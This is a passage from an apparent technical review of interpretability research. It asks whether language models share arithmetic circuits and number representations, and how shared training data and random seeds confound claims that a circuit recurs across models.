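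The evidence is stronger for a shared representation than for a shared algorithm. The paper's evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm is that each contains a helix for the sum. But a model could produce such a helix in other ways, and the small networks show how easily researchers can mistake vector addition for a Clock.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues instead that language models use a "bag of heuristics", neurons that each apply a simple rule. For example, one neuron in layer 30 favours the answer 5, and the paper classifies it as responding to results between 4 and 6. Many such rules together can single out the right answer, even though no neuron computes the sum by itself.

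The helix and heuristics accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. A helix encodes a number's size and last digit, so neurons that read it could look like rules for ranges and endings. The two pathways for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for approximate size and one for the last digit, would fit either account. Researchers could test this by changing the helix for the sum from 36 to 46 and checking whether neurons that favour answers around 36 become less active and those that favour answers around 46 become more active. If the neurons did not respond, the helix and the heuristics would be separate mechanisms. The reconciliation of Clock and Pizza does not settle the question, because it covers only small networks trained on modular addition.

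### When models agree because their text does

A feature can also recur in many models because they share training text. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined how models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. In every pretrained model tested, the number vectors had components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. These models included transformers, recurrent networks and older word embeddings (fixed lists of word vectors). But the same periods also appeared in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text.

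Periodic components in a model's number vectors do not prove that the model can use them. Fu and colleagues trained several networks with about 300 million parameters on the same ten billion tokens, then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its vector. Kappa, which measures accuracy corrected for chance, was 0.85 for a transformer but near zero for an LSTM, an older recurrent network, even though the LSTM's period-10 component was larger. When they replaced every number in the text with a random one drawn at the usual frequencies, the transformer kept its periodic components but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. When they swapped number sequences between documents, separating the numbers from the words around them, kappa fell to 0.29.

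Models trained only on addition show that representations can vary when the task does not favor a particular kind of solution. When the models added numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three, two different optimizers produced similar representations. Each group in the answer is a sum that wraps around at 1,000, which favors periodic representations. When every number was a single token and no sum exceeded 999, nothing wrapped around, and the representations varied with the optimizer and seed. With one of the optimizers, the model generalized under one seed but not the other. Because all these models trained only on addition, the rarity of addition in the training data cannot explain the difference.

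Shared training text confounds most comparisons between language models. All Pythia models train on The Pile, and Tigges and colleagues suggest that models of different sizes may learn tasks at similar times because they see those tasks equally often. Different model families usually train on different corpora, but much of the text comes from the same web pages. A circuit that recurs in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama might be a natural solution for transformers, or it might depend on something their training text has in common.

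Overlapping documents and similar statistics are separate possible explanations for what two models share. If two models complete the same famous quotation from memory, the cause may be that both corpora contain it, which researchers could test by removing it from one. Copying is harder to test because two corpora with no documents in common would still both contain names that repeat within a page. Training one model on each half of a web crawl would rule out shared documents as the explanation but leave shared statistics in place. To test the effect of the statistics, researchers have to change them, as Fu and colleagues did with numbers and Şahin and colleagues did with the training signal for repeated pairs.

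### What one model's circuit can tell us

A researcher who has tested a circuit well in one model can conclude that the model uses that mechanism on inputs like those tested. Given the Pythia results, the researcher can also reasonably expect other models in the same family to use the same broad algorithm for a simple, common task. The evidence doesn't justify expecting the same attention heads, and even the algorithm is uncertain for rare patterns or hard tasks.

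| Comparison | What recurrence would support | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Several seeds | This design and corpus reliably produce the circuit | A feature of the design or the corpus |
| Several sizes, same corpus | The circuit does not depend on one model size | The shared corpus |
| Several families | The circuit does not depend on one architecture | Overlapping text and similar statistics |
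| Same design, altered statistics | The circuit does not need the altered property | Other properties that the corpora share |

The number of seeds limits the first conclusion. If a circuit forms in a share $q$ of training runs, the chance of finding it in all of $n$ runs is $q^n$. Suppose we reject only values of $q$ that would make the result less than 5% likely. Finding the circuit in one run out of one then rules out only shares below 5%, while five out of five rules out shares below about 55%, and ten out of ten rules out shares below 74%.

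Researchers could test whether the data mixture determines the circuit by extending the PolyPythias, which provide ten seeds at each of five sizes for one corpus. They could train a second set with the same design, tokenizer and number of tokens, but a different share of code. They would then run the same transfer tests on code and prose in every model and compare the variation between mixtures with the variation between seeds. If thresholds matter, the mixtures should differ most on patterns that only some seeds learn, and hardly at all on copying repeated names.
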